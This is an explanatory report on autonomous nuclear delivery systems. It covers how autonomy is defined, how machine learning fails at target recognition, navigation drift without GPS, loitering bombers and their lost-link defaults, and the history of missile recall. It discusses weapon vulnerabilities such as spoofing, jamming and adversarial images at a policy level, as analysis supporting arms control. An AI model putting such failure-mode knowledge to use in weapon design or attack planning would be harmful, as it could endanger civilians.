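# Autonomous nuclear delivery systems: what AI would add, how well machines identify targets, and the case for a limit

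## What an autonomous nuclear delivery system is

A nuclear delivery system is the missile, aircraft or underwater vehicle that carries a nuclear warhead to its target. In an autonomous one, software would do some of what a crew does now or what planners settle before launch, such as steering around an obstacle, waiting in an area while leaders decide, or even picking the target. Artificial intelligence (AI), in the loose sense of software that performs tasks people usually perform, already helps to guide conventional drones and missiles. Every nuclear-armed state is modernizing its arsenal, so how much of this technology to use in nuclear delivery systems has become a practical question. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 4,012 of them deployed with missiles and aircraft.

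### Three decisions

A nuclear strike takes three decisions: whether to use a nuclear weapon, which target to hit, and what path the weapon should take. Different people make them, often at different times. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use, but Strategic Command and the combatant commands nominate, vet and select the targets (Su, Wan et al., 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*). A guidance computer then keeps the missile on course. Autonomous delivery concerns the last two decisions and begins after a human order has launched the weapon.

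Automated retaliatory launch, in which a machine takes part in the decision to use nuclear weapons, is a separate subject. The known example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union deployed in 1986. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how it would work. If sensors registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, contact with the leadership had failed, and nobody switched the system off within a set time, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker. They could then send up rockets that would transmit launch codes to the missile silos. The missiles would fly along fixed courses to targets that people had chosen. A country could automate launch in this way with ordinary missiles, or have a torpedo that searches for its own target but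 leaves port only on a president's order.

Automated launch and autonomous delivery also appeal to governments for different reasons. An automated launch system is supposed to make a threat believable by taking the choice away from a leader who might not follow through. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested this on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO steps in. Automating the threat made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe it. The parliamentarians became nine points more likely to favour backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Autonomous delivery does not change a leader's freedom to choose. Hruby and Miller see its main operational benefit as the ability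 to manoeuvre around missile defences and obstacles on long uncrewed routes.

Political commitments so far mostly cover the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to begin or end nuclear use. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, records both commitments and adds that a 2025 Chinese white paper returned to the broader phrase "relevant weapon systems". The plainer reading of "executing" in the US review stops at the launch order, though the word could be stretched to cover a weapon's flight.

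The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons have a different emphasis. Their expert group agreed on a working description of such weapons in September 2026. Su and colleagues note that the International Committee of the Red Cross asked at the talks for human control over selecting and attacking targets. States have said far less about who must select the target of a nuclear weapon, perhaps because people have always done it.

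### Full and semi-autonomy

Hruby and Miller, who want governments to consider banning fully autonomous nuclear weapons, define full autonomy strictly. It would include the ability to change trajectory, detect and avoid obstacles or interceptors, identify a target automatically, loiter, or return home, all without human engagement. Loitering means waiting in an area after launch while the decision to strike is still open. A semi-autonomous system performs some of these functions on its own, while a human has set the others in advance or still controls them.

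The list ends in "or", which leaves some doubt about whether a single ability would be enough. Their assessment of Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, suggests that it would not. They judge it to be probably semi-autonomous because, although it may be able to steer around obstacles, its operators probably fix the point of detonation before launch. The classification therefore depends mostly on the target. A weapon with a preset target, meaning a specific place or object that people chose before launch and that the weapon cannot change, is still semi-autonomous no matter how sophisticated its navigation is.

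Today's main delivery systems are not autonomous in this sense. A ballistic missile has no contact with people after launch and makes small corrections to hold its trajectory, but planners chose its target and course beforehand. Crewed bombers and submarines can do nearly everything on the list, but the crew does it, and the weapons they release also have preselected targets and predetermined trajectories.

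Other definitions depend on how closely people supervise the system. On the scale used by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020), a system is semi-autonomous if an operator actively controls it, human-supervised if an operator oversees it and can step in, and fully autonomous if nobody directly oversees it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) likewise uses "full autonomy" for a system that works without human supervision for a period of time. Taken strictly, these definitions would make a ballistic missile in flight fully autonomous, even though it has nothing left to decide. SIPRI deals with such cases by separately grading how sophisticated the machine's decision-making is. A machine that follows predefined procedures is usually called "automatic", although SIPRI acknowledges that experts dispute the boundaries. For nuclear weapons,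 the list of functions is the more useful test, because supervision alone cannot distinguish a missile on a fixed course from a torpedo that searches for ships.

Hruby and Miller wrote in August 2021 that no nuclear weapon or delivery vehicle was a lethal autonomous weapon. That is probably still true. In October 2025, Su and colleagues reported a general belief that no autonomous nuclear system was yet in operation. Kristensen and Korda assume that nuclear forces use AI mainly for support work, such as predictive maintenance and training simulators, and not for launch authority or targeting. They are writing about command and control, though, so their assumption applies only indirectly to the weapons themselves.

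Some weapons are moving closer to meeting the definition. Saalman lists AI-related functions in several Chinese weapons that can carry nuclear warheads, including precision guidance and manoeuvrability in the DF-26 missile and autonomy in the CJ-10 cruise missile. As reported, these are separate functions, which would make the weapons semi-autonomous at most. Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik flew a long test in October 2025 but is probably several years from deployment. All of this evidence comes from open sources, and Russia has not disclosed how much autonomy it intends for its new weapons, so although no weapon is known to meet the definition, the existence of one cannot be ruled out.

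### Rules and learned patterns

Two kinds of software could give a weapon these abilities, and they fail in different ways.

Rules-based software follows if-then instructions that people wrote. Aircraft autopilots and nuclear power plant control systems work this way, as did much of the automation in cold war nuclear forces. SIPRI (2024) lists help with rapid missile targeting and missile guidance among that automation's uses. Engineers can read the rules and predict what the software will do. But the software has no sound response to conditions that no rule covers, so people have to keep extending the rules to new situations. For example, an underwater vehicle with rules for charted ridges may have none for a net laid last week.

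Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with statistical patterns that software extracts from large sets of examples. Training a system to recognise one type of object may take millions of pictures of it. The method suits tasks that are hard to reduce to rules, especially recognising objects in images, radar returns or sonar. But the results are probabilities, and the designers often cannot tell which patterns the software has learned. If the input differs from the training data, the output can be wrong in ways they did not foresee. Hruby and Miller call this "brittle failure", and use the same term when a rule-based system meets a situation for which it has no rule.

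SIPRI cites two experiments that show how strange the errors can be. In one, the software completely mislabelled an image after changes too slight for the human eye to see. In the other, researchers produced images that people could not recognise, and the software identified them as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence.

Those experiments date from 2014 and 2015, and recognition software has improved enormously since. But it still depends on training data, which is a problem for nuclear weapons. Real data are scarce, so developers would have to fill some of the gaps with simulations, and an opponent would have good reason to present the sensors with something the training data lacked. For reasons like these, Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be early adopters of machine learning in nuclear operations. That is plausible for a weapon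 on a fixed route. But a weapon that has to find a moving ship would probably need more than hand-written rules, because nobody can write out how every ship looks or sounds from every angle and in every sea.

### Deterrence, missile defence and the law of war

Arguments about autonomous delivery also draw on ideas from nuclear strategy and law. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. If two rivals are each certain to be able to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, neither has much to gain by striking first. This mutual vulnerability arguably helped keep the peace between nuclear powers in the twentieth century. Strategic stability is the broader condition in which no nuclear state has a strong reason to strike first or to build up its arsenal. Su and colleagues call the absence of a strong reason to strike first crisis stability, and the absence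 of a strong reason to build up arms race stability.

Missile defence means the sensors and interceptors that track incoming missiles and try to destroy them. A state that doubts its warheads would get through has a motive to buy weapons that can dodge interceptors, and Hruby and Miller regard missile defences as a significant driver of new offensive nuclear weapons. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to take precautions, and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain.

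Autonomy can strengthen or weaken stability. An autonomous weapon that evades defences may reassure its owner that a second strike would succeed. But one that can find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces puts that opponent's second strike in doubt, the danger SIPRI (2025) points to.

### Five test systems

The five example weapons below make definitions easier to judge. They range from a missile with no autonomy in the relevant sense to a fully autonomous weapon. The bomber and the carrier-hunting vehicle are hypothetical, but the others have counterparts in service or under development.

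| Test system | Who or what fixes the target | Steering | Human contact after dispatch | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo-based ballistic missile | People, before launch | Predetermined course | None | Below semi-autonomous |
| Cruise missile that matches terrain | People, before launch | Software corrects the course against a stored map | Little or none | Semi-autonomous |
| Underwater vehicle with a preset target | People, before launch | Software, perhaps including obstacle avoidance | Little or none | Semi-autonomous |
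| Uncrewed bomber that loiters | People, by radio | Software flies and waits; people can redirect it | Radio link, while it lasts | Semi-autonomous |
| Underwater vehicle that searches for aircraft carriers | Software, during the mission | Software | None | Fully autonomous |

The baseline is the silo-based missile, such as America's Minuteman III. Kristensen and Korda expect the Minuteman III to stay in service until at least 2050 because its replacement is late, so weapons with almost no autonomy will remain in use for decades. The cruise missile adds software that compares the ground below with a stored map and corrects the course. The underwater vehicle with a preset target resembles Poseidon as Hruby and Miller describe it. People would choose a harbour or coastal city as the target, but it is unclear how much of the route the software could plan alone.

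The uncrewed bomber departs from stated American plans. The B-21, the new American heavy bomber, is to have optional autonomy for conventional missions only, and Hruby and Miller report that all its nuclear missions will be under human control. Horowitz and colleagues explain why a state might still want a nuclear-armed drone that can stay in the air for a long time, because it would offer extra ways to signal resolve or to strike. The imagined bomber's operators choose its target by radio and can order it home. Its place in the table depends on its lost-link default, which is the behaviour its operators set in case the radio link fails. The bomber remains semi-autonomous if that default is to return to base, but would become a fully autonomous weapon partway through its mission if the default is to find something to attack.

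The carrier-hunting vehicle is further from anything known to exist, but Hruby and Miller think interest could grow in nuclear weapons that identify and pursue mobile targets such as carrier groups. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a state might turn to torpedoes that select their own targets to strengthen its second strike. People would still have decided that this vehicle should attack aircraft carriers, and perhaps in which sea, but it would have no preset target because the software would choose the specific ship.

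## Navigation and obstacle detection without a human operator

Even with a preset target, a weapon on a long route must keep track of its own position. It may also need obstacle detection, which means sensing terrain, objects or defences in time to steer around them. Crews do both on bombers and submarines, while an uncrewed vehicle relies on software that usually repeats the same few steps.

### From following a route to choosing one

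*A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) describes how software steers underwater vehicles around obstacles, and uncrewed aircraft use much the same steps. The software estimates the vehicle's position and takes in data about the surroundings from sonar, radar, lasers or cameras. It adds what it finds to a map and checks whether the planned path is still clear. If not, it plans a new stretch. It then sends commands to the motors and rudders and repeats the process.

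Before departure, a global planner lays out the whole route from existing charts. On the way, a local planner uses live sensor data to plan the next short stretch. Vishwakarma and colleagues point out that global plans often become outdated or unworkable mid-mission, because currents shift and charts do not show drifting objects.

A vehicle goes from following a route to choosing one when its software replans by generating a path that nobody laid down beforehand. If a terrain-matching cruise missile detects that it is 200 metres left of its line and steers back, its software has corrected its estimate of the missile's position, but people chose the line. An underwater vehicle that detects a net and switches to a backup route that planners stored in advance is also still carrying out a human plan.

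A 50-metre detour around a rock hardly matters, but a new route between two islands could take a nuclear weapon through the waters of a country that the planners meant to avoid. Hruby and Miller's label "semi-autonomous" does not distinguish a weapon that can only steer around a rock from one that can change its whole route.

### Keeping position without satellites

Satellite navigation, such as the American GPS, is the easiest way for a vehicle to find its position. A receiver calculates it from the timing of signals from several satellites. The signals do not reach a submerged vehicle, and in the air an opponent can jam or spoof them. Jamming covers the signals with radio noise, leaving the receiver without a position. This is easy to detect, and the software can then switch to other methods. Spoofing supplies false signals that make the receiver calculate a wrong position. The software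 may not detect a good spoof unless it checks the satellite position against other sensors.

Hruby and Miller warned in 2021 that false GPS coordinates can alter a drone's flight path and that jamming equipment is cheap and technologically simple. A state that plans for nuclear war has to expect false coordinates and jamming, so its weapons need a way to navigate without satellites.

The oldest method is dead reckoning, which starts from a known position and adds up every movement since. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software converts these into speed, direction and distance. The method needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but errors accumulate because each estimate builds on the last. A constant error in measured speed makes the position error grow in proportion to time. A constant error in measured acceleration makes the position error grow at first with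 the square of time, because the speed error also keeps growing. Updating the estimate more often helps a little. In simulations for *Instantaneous Planning, Control and Safety for Navigation in Unknown Underwater Spaces* (2026), more frequent updates reduced the position error of an underwater vehicle that relied only on dead reckoning, but the error still accumulated.

To remove accumulated error, the vehicle has to recognise something outside itself. Terrain-matching software compares measured heights or depths with a stored map to find where they fit. Cruise missiles have used this method for decades, and the literature that *A Cubic Cramér-Rao Path-Length Law for Scalar-Map Localisation* (2026) cites extends it to maps of the Earth's gravity and magnetic field. Visual matching does the same with camera images. Neither method drifts, but both need an accurate, recent map and a landscape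 with distinctive features. Vishwakarma and colleagues note that matching can fail over a flat seabed or where the terrain has changed since the survey. Changed terrain could be a particular problem for a second strike, since a weapon launched after a nuclear attack might fly over cities and forests that no longer match its map.

A 2025 contest in Germany gave some idea of how much matching helps. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning drone, which flew below 25 metres without satellite navigation. A laser scanner measured the trees and buildings around it, and software matched the measurements to existing height data. On a flight of 1,256 metres over forest, the typical position error was 53 metres with dead reckoning and 7 metres with matching. On two other flights, dead reckoning was already accurate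 to within 10 metres, and matching made the result slightly worse. Over open fields, the drone found little to match. Some rival teams tried to match camera images with satellite photographs, which was highly unreliable so close to the ground but can work from higher up.

### How far off course

Navigation drift adds up over the distances that matter for nuclear weapons. Suppose an underwater vehicle travels 5,000 km at 50 km/h, a trip of 100 hours, and its position error grows by 0.5 km for every 100 km travelled. By the end of the trip, the error would be 25 km. These round numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

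If the errors are all in the same direction, the vehicle ends up 0.005 × 5,000 = 25 km from its estimated position. If the error on each 100 km leg is independent of the others, the errors partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of legs, to 0.5 × √50, or about 3.5 km. The actual error is probably between these two figures, because some causes, such as a misaligned sensor, persist for the whole trip, while others vary along the way. A successful match with a seabed map every 500 km would keep the error below about 2.5 km even in the worse case, not counting errors in the map.

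The assumed rate of 0.5 per cent is not especially pessimistic. *BRINA* (2026) reports errors of 0.7 to 6.6 per cent over 100-metre stretches in sea trials of a sonar-based navigation system. Those figures cannot simply be scaled up to an ocean crossing, because short-range errors tend to cancel and a large military vehicle can carry much better inertial sensors. But even a vehicle with a fifth of the assumed drift could be 5 km off at the end of the trip.

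A large nuclear weapon would still destroy a harbour if it missed by 3.5 km, an error that would usually make a conventional weapon ineffective. Hardened targets such as missile silos require more accuracy. But an error of 25 km could put the explosion in another city, or across a border in a country that is not at war. The weapon would then destroy something the people who launched it had not chosen, even though its software had no authority to select targets. A preset target therefore guarantees human control over what the weapon hits only if the weapon can determine its position accurately.

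The acceptable failure rate also differs between conventional drones and nuclear weapons. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the American think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. It did so by removing the need for constant manual control and for a radio link that Russian jamming could cut. This is impressive evidence that autonomy works in real electronic warfare, but Ukrainian forces accept a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target and can send another cheap drone if the first one fails. Two or three failures in ten would be far more serious if each drone carried a nuclear warhead.

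### Little time in the air, little information under water

Speed is the main difficulty in the air. The drone in the German contest kept a map of its surroundings 60 metres across, updated ten times a second, so it could plan about 30 metres ahead. On its longest flight it averaged 1.4 metres per second, which gave it around 20 seconds to avoid an obstacle at the edge of the map. Werner and colleagues found that the size of the map limited how fast their drone could fly, and therefore how far it could get on one battery. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would cover the same 30 metres in an eighth of a second. A missile can carry sensors with a much longer range, but at that speed it would still have only four seconds to identify an obstacle detected a kilometre away, find a way round it and turn.

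Underwater vehicles mostly move slowly and have more time to react, but they have poor information about their surroundings. Cameras capture very little in deep or murky water, so the vehicles rely on sonar, which gives sparse and noisy data. Echoes from the seabed and the surface can also make it hard to tell a fixed feature from a moving object. Large parts of the seabed lack detailed maps.

The vehicle also can't easily get help from its operators. Radio travels only a short way through seawater. Sound can carry messages up to about 20 km, according to Vishwakarma and colleagues, but it is slow and carries little data. Operators could place acoustic beacons along a route to give exact positions, as survey companies do, but a weapon crossing an ocean towards an enemy coast can hardly count on finding any. A crewed submarine has the same trouble with sonar and radio, but its crew can slow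 down, think and change the plan, while an uncrewed vehicle can handle only what its designers prepared it for.

### What vehicles have managed so far

Underwater vehicles can now travel very long distances on their own power. Marine Technology News' *Cellula Robotics, DRDC Advance Long-Endurance AUV Development Through Sustained* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Envoy, a Canadian vehicle powered by a hydrogen fuel cell, covered 2,023 km in 385 hours and made more than 4,000 turns and manoeuvres. Envoy never surfaced, according to Engineers Ireland's *World first as submarine drone speeds 2000km underwater on hydrogen power*. An earlier British vehicle, Autosub Long Range, travelled almost as far over five weeks, but Marine Technology News reported that it surfaced roughly every 24 hours to send data and receive new instructions.

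Envoy therefore removed one reason for human contact. Marine Technology News gave no position error, so the demonstration does not establish how well the vehicle navigated. A vehicle can stay submerged for 16 days and still drift far off course.

The US Navy wants this kind of endurance in a larger vehicle. *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Navy asked for an uncrewed submarine that could manoeuvre without GPS, stay underwater for long periods and place payloads on the seabed. In March 2026 it chose Dive-XL, made by the defence company Anduril. Breaking Defense's *DIU, Navy tap Anduril to prototype Dive-XL autonomous submarine* (2026) adds that the contract required a long-range demonstration within four months.

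Much of the public evidence on such vehicles comes from their makers. Anduril states a range of over 2,000 nautical miles (about 3,700 km) for Dive-XL, and Boeing states 6,500 nautical miles for Orca, its uncrewed submarine for the Navy. Both figures are for expected performance. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Autonomous Undersea Vehicle Completes 100-Hour Demonstration* describes an actual Dive-XL voyage of 100 hours, at the time the longest for a vehicle of its class. In a press release published in Naval News' *DIU and U.S. Navy select Anduril for XL-AUV program*, Anduril also reports 42,355 km and 6,752 hours of missions by its underwater vehicles. Those totals combine many trips, so they are little help in estimating the navigation error at the end of a single long one.

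The longest recent voyage, by the American ocean glider Redwing, depended on people and ended early. Redwing set out in October 2025 to become the first autonomous underwater vehicle to circle the globe. It had covered 5,748 km by late April 2026, according to Rutgers University's online tracker, which also recorded a GPS position when the glider surfaced. Engineers and more than 50 students had the job of helping keep it on course, according to Marine Technology News. Redwing was then damaged, and an international group of scientists and sailors retrieved it in May, according to GOOS's *Redwing recovery*.

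Vehicles cannot surface under ice, and their missions there are much shorter. *Ocean planet exploration recovery of NIPR AUV MONACA* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Japanese team in Antarctica was aiming for a total of just 2 km without a cable. *Enabling Under Ice Glider Operations* (Wang, 2026) describes software that starts a contingency plan when something goes wrong. A research glider needs such a plan to save the instrument and its data, but it is less obvious what a safe plan would be for a nuclear weapon, since turning back, sinking and carrying on all have serious drawbacks.

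The German drone contest tested autonomy more than range. The organisers handed out a 9 km course on a paper map half an hour before the mission, banned reconnaissance flights, and had a fire engine spray curtains of water as obstacles. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously, and two of those drifted too far to reach more than two waypoints. The winner's longest flight was 1.4 km. Werner and colleagues list six of the winner's flights at the contest site: three ended because of low batteries, one because of a software fault, one because of a hardware fault, and one finished as planned. The results show how many separate parts have to work at once, though small drones built on modest budgets are not evidence of what a military aircraft can do.

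### The problems of 2021

In 2021 Hruby and Miller wrote that algorithms still struggled to identify objects reliably, respond in real time, plan and control routes without GPS, and defend against cyberattacks. They also thought vehicles needed faster and more energy-efficient computers.

Onboard computing is now much less of an obstacle. The winning drone did all its mapping, planning and position-keeping in flight on a small ordinary computer. It responded in real time, though it flew at little more than walking pace. Navigation without GPS now works where the terrain is distinctive and the map is good, and Ukraine has shown that drones can reach targets through heavy jamming. But navigation remains difficult on long journeys over featureless ground or seabed, and CSIS still counted undersea autonomy among the major challenges ahead. None of the long underwater voyages involved an opponent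 trying to mislead the vehicle.

Cyberattack is the least resolved of the four. A vehicle that doesn't use satellite navigation is immune to GPS spoofing, but someone could still tamper with its stored maps or software before launch. Detecting obstacles requires much less than reliably identifying objects, because to avoid a collision, software only has to establish that something is in the way, not whether it is a warship or a ferry.

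### What a nuclear state would gain

Autonomous delivery systems appeal to nuclear states mainly because they could travel longer routes without a crew and get around missile defences. Both abilities depend on good navigation. An ordinary ballistic warhead follows a predictable arc, which makes it easier to intercept. A vehicle that travels close to the ground or deep under water may escape detection altogether. Hruby and Miller point out that such a vehicle would reassure its owner about a second strike and raise the cost of the opponent's defences.

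But much of this benefit doesn't require software to choose the route. Planners can already give a cruise missile a low, winding course around the radars they know about. Live obstacle detection helps with threats they don't know about, such as a radar that has moved. How much it helps depends on how good the opponent's defences are and how quickly they change. Whether any state has funded it yet is also unclear, since Poseidon's guidance remains undisclosed. Hruby and Miller expect full autonomy to become more attractive if air and space defences improve substantially, or if arsenals shrink and each remaining weapon matters more.

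## Loitering and recall

A weapon that navigates well can reach its target without a crew, and if it can also loiter, it can delay the strike while leaders are still deciding. An ordinary missile launch combines the order to send the weapon with the order to use it, but loitering separates the two. Horowitz and colleagues point out that launching a vehicle that can loiter does not necessarily mean an attack is coming. A government that fears losing its bombers on the ground could send them up early and decide later. It could also issue a recall, an order after launch that makes a weapon return, divert or disable itself.

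### Endurance, patrols and loitering

A weapon can have great endurance, meaning it can keep going for a long time, without loitering. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that Poseidon, at its reported top speed of 70 knots, would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait and 57 hours from the Barents Sea. If it has a preset target and cannot receive orders, the decision to strike is final at launch, and the weapon could still be on its way when leaders agree a ceasefire the next day. North Korea has reported that its underwater drone Haeil cruised in loops for more than two days, which is evidence of endurance but doesn't prove that it was loitering or show whether anyone could have called it off.

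A missile submarine on patrol keeps the decision to launch open, sometimes for months, but its missiles stay in their tubes until the crew acts on an order. On the imagined uncrewed bomber, nobody would have physical control of the warhead, so control would depend on the radio link and the onboard software.

### What a weapon needs in order to wait

Horowitz and colleagues put the longest B-2 bomber missions at 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had already flown for 80. They expected a drone refuelled in flight to stay up for several days, until its engine lubricants ran low or something broke.

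A bomber that keeps fuel for the trip home can't wait as long. Suppose it flies at 800 km/h, has fuel for 15 hours and waits 4,000 km from its base. It needs five hours to get there and five to get back, which leaves five for waiting. If it kept only enough fuel to reach a target 2,000 km farther on, it could wait for seven and a half hours, so keeping enough fuel to return shortens the wait by a third.

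The bomber also needs a radio link and a way to detect when the link has failed, since silence could mean either that nobody has sent an order or that an opponent has blocked one. Regular test messages solve this, because the software can treat several missed messages in a row as a lost link. The system also needs a rule about who may release the weapon and a way to check that an order came from that person. The operators must decide before departure what the bomber will do if it loses the link.

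### The American airborne alert

The United States kept crewed, nuclear-armed bombers waiting in the air for much of the 1960s. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describes an earlier trial called Head Start, in which nuclear-armed B-52s flew continuously from September to December 1958 on a route from Maine over Canada and Greenland. Headquarters sent them frequent radio messages that needed no answer. A different kind of message would have committed them to combat, and without it they were to stay in their orbits.

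Time's *SAC'S DEADLY DAILY DOZEN* describes a later, larger alert that kept twelve B-52s with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock. The pilot and two other crew members had to authenticate a coded order before their bomber could head for its target.

The Air Force had already decided what crews should do if no order arrived. *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, published by the State Department, explains the "fail safe" rule to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crews would take off on warning, fly to a set point and turn back unless they received the "go" word. In tests, the word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft.

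That figure helps explain why it matters so much whether bombers turn back or attack by default. Suppose each of twelve bombers has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing a message. If they turn back unless ordered to attack, the order would still reach eleven or twelve of them in most cases, so the loss to deterrence is small. If they attack unless recalled, the chance that at least one misses the recall is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent, and a single missed recall could start a nuclear war.

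No bomber on airborne alert ever attacked by mistake, but the flights were dangerous. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain. Two of its four hydrogen bombs hit the ground and their conventional explosives went off, scattering plutonium. The US Navy needed nearly three months to recover another bomb from the sea. Two years later, a B-52 with a fire on board crashed near Thule in Greenland and also spread plutonium. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. The United States ended the continuous airborne alert after the Thule crash.

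Americans had also tried to build a missile that could wait without a crew. Under Project Pluto (1957–1964), engineers developed a ramjet that used a nuclear reactor to heat the air, so the missile could have circled over the ocean for a very long time before an order to attack. They ran the engine on the ground in Nevada, but the missile never flew. It would have left a trail of radioactive exhaust, and nobody had a good way to end a test flight. One plan was to fly it in loops over the Pacific and then ditch it in deep water. By then ballistic missiles could do the job faster, and the government cancelled the project. Russia has revived the idea with the Burevestnik, which Moscow has said can stay aloft for days.

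### If the uncrewed bomber loses its link

If the test messages stop while the uncrewed bomber is circling over the sea, two and a half hours from its target, its software cannot determine whether the cause is jamming, a broken antenna or the destruction of headquarters. Strong encryption can keep an opponent from forging an order, but not from blocking one. The effect of jamming therefore depends on what the bomber is programmed to do when it loses contact.

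If the bomber returns by default when it loses contact, a broken antenna only ends the patrol. But this default weakens deterrence, because an opponent can send the bomber home by jamming the link or destroying the command posts, and a second strike is supposed to survive that kind of attack. The bomber may also fail to return, since it has to find its way, perhaps without satellite navigation, to a base that may no longer exist. Horowitz and colleagues cite the American RQ-170, a stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011 and left sensitive technology in Iranian hands. They conclude that a return-home setting cannot always guarantee control.

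The bomber could instead disable itself by making the warhead unusable and ditching in the sea. This would prevent an unwanted strike even if the aircraft were too damaged to get home. But every false alarm about the link would destroy a bomber and a warhead and leave nuclear material on the seabed. An opponent could destroy the whole patrol by jamming the link, which makes this the worst default for deterrence. Self-disabling makes more sense as a backup for a bomber that cannot return.

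A bomber that continues to its target when it loses contact is much harder to stop by jamming, and jamming it brings on the strike. A government that expects to lose its headquarters early in a war might want such a bomber. But a broken antenna could then start a nuclear war. A third country could also start one by jamming the link to set two enemies against each other, a version of what Horowitz and colleagues call catalytic escalation.

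If leaders sent the bomber up to wait, they have not yet decided to use nuclear weapons, and this default would make the decision for them if the radio link failed. In that respect, the bomber would resemble the Soviet Perimeter system without the duty officers. Yet it would still count as semi-autonomous on the test used so far, because people chose its target. For loitering weapons, the lost-link default matters at least as much as who picks the target.

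Operators could combine the defaults, for example by setting the bomber to return in peacetime and to continue once a war has begun. That would remove most of the everyday risk, but the dangerous setting would be active when links are most likely to fail. An opponent also could not reliably tell which setting was active, since software is hard to inspect from outside.

Cutting the link altogether would close off some routes for hackers, but Horowitz and colleagues note that malware could still get in through maintenance software on the ground. The operators would also lose the ability to recall the bomber, which was the main reason to have it wait.

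### Conventional weapons that loiter

Several armed forces already use loitering munitions. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) defines these as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over, detect and explode into targets. Its companion survey, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023), covers 24 types, which at least 16 states have acquired. Their flight times are short by nuclear standards, at five hours for Taiwan's Chien Hsiang and nine for Israel's Harpy and Harop.

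Endurance alone is a poor guide to how much control people keep over a weapon. The two Israeli weapons have the same maker and the same stated range, but people control them very differently. The Harpy flies to its waiting area and searches for radar signals on frequencies that people specified in advance. If it finds a match, it can attack without an operator's approval. The Harop has cameras and a two-way link, so an operator can choose the target on a video screen and call off the attack. Most of the 24 types are advertised as giving operators similar control.

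The conventionally armed Harpy drones also have defaults comparable to the nuclear ones. If the target radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off its attack and resumes circling. Operators can program a newer model, the Harpy NG, to attack a second target or ditch in a chosen area if it does not find the first. Ditching a small explosive drone is a minor loss, but ditching a nuclear warhead or sending it to a second target would be serious.

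Much of this information comes from manufacturers, and Watts and Bode caution that they cannot know whether armed forces use the autonomous functions. Bode and Watts still find that longer flights over larger areas make it harder to predict where, when and against whom a weapon will strike, and they want states to limit both flight time and area. A time limit would conflict with the main appeal of a nuclear version, which is that it can wait a long time before striking.

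### Why missiles cannot be called back

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) attributes this partly to physics and partly to policy. The engines of an intercontinental ballistic missile burn for about five minutes. The missile then coasts along an arc for another 20 to 25 minutes and cannot turn round. A recall order could only make it destroy itself, disarm its warhead or, during the climb, head off into space. Radio signals could reach it except for a short period during re-entry, when hot gas surrounds the warhead.

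American missiles lack a receiver for such an order because the military did not want one. Test missiles usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by remote control if the missile flies off course. The Strategic Air Command refused to put these explosives on operational missiles because it feared the Soviet Union would learn how to trigger them. General Thomas Power, one of the command's early leaders, warned that a recall mechanism would let enemy agents "dud" the weapons.

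The physicist Sherman Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, made the most detailed public case for being able to destroy a missile after launch. He wanted a safeguard against accidental and unauthorised launches, and his unusual legal argument relied on the 1971 Accidents Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it after such an accident. Nearly twenty years later, the United States still could not do this to a missile in flight.

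Frankel proposed that each missile carry a secret random number and destroy itself if it received the same number by satellite. A 32-digit binary code has about 4.3 billion possibilities, so an opponent who made 100 guesses would have about a one in 43 million chance of success. Spies were a more serious worry, so Frankel suggested splitting the codes between several sites and adding another code that would switch off the destruct mechanism once leaders had irrevocably decided on war. That would protect a deliberate attack from sabotage, but leaders could no longer call it off.

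Retired submarine commanders objected that the added complexity could make the weapons less reliable. Another objection was that a president who could abort missiles might "play chicken" by launching them as a bluff. Frankel replied that forty years of nuclear history gave little reason to expect this. That reply is weak, because no president in those forty years could have called the missiles back. Frankel also thought that an abort option would make launching on warning more credible, since leaders would have about 20 more minutes to check whether an attack was real. But the option could equally tempt them to launch on poor evidence, and the target country might fire back before the abort came.

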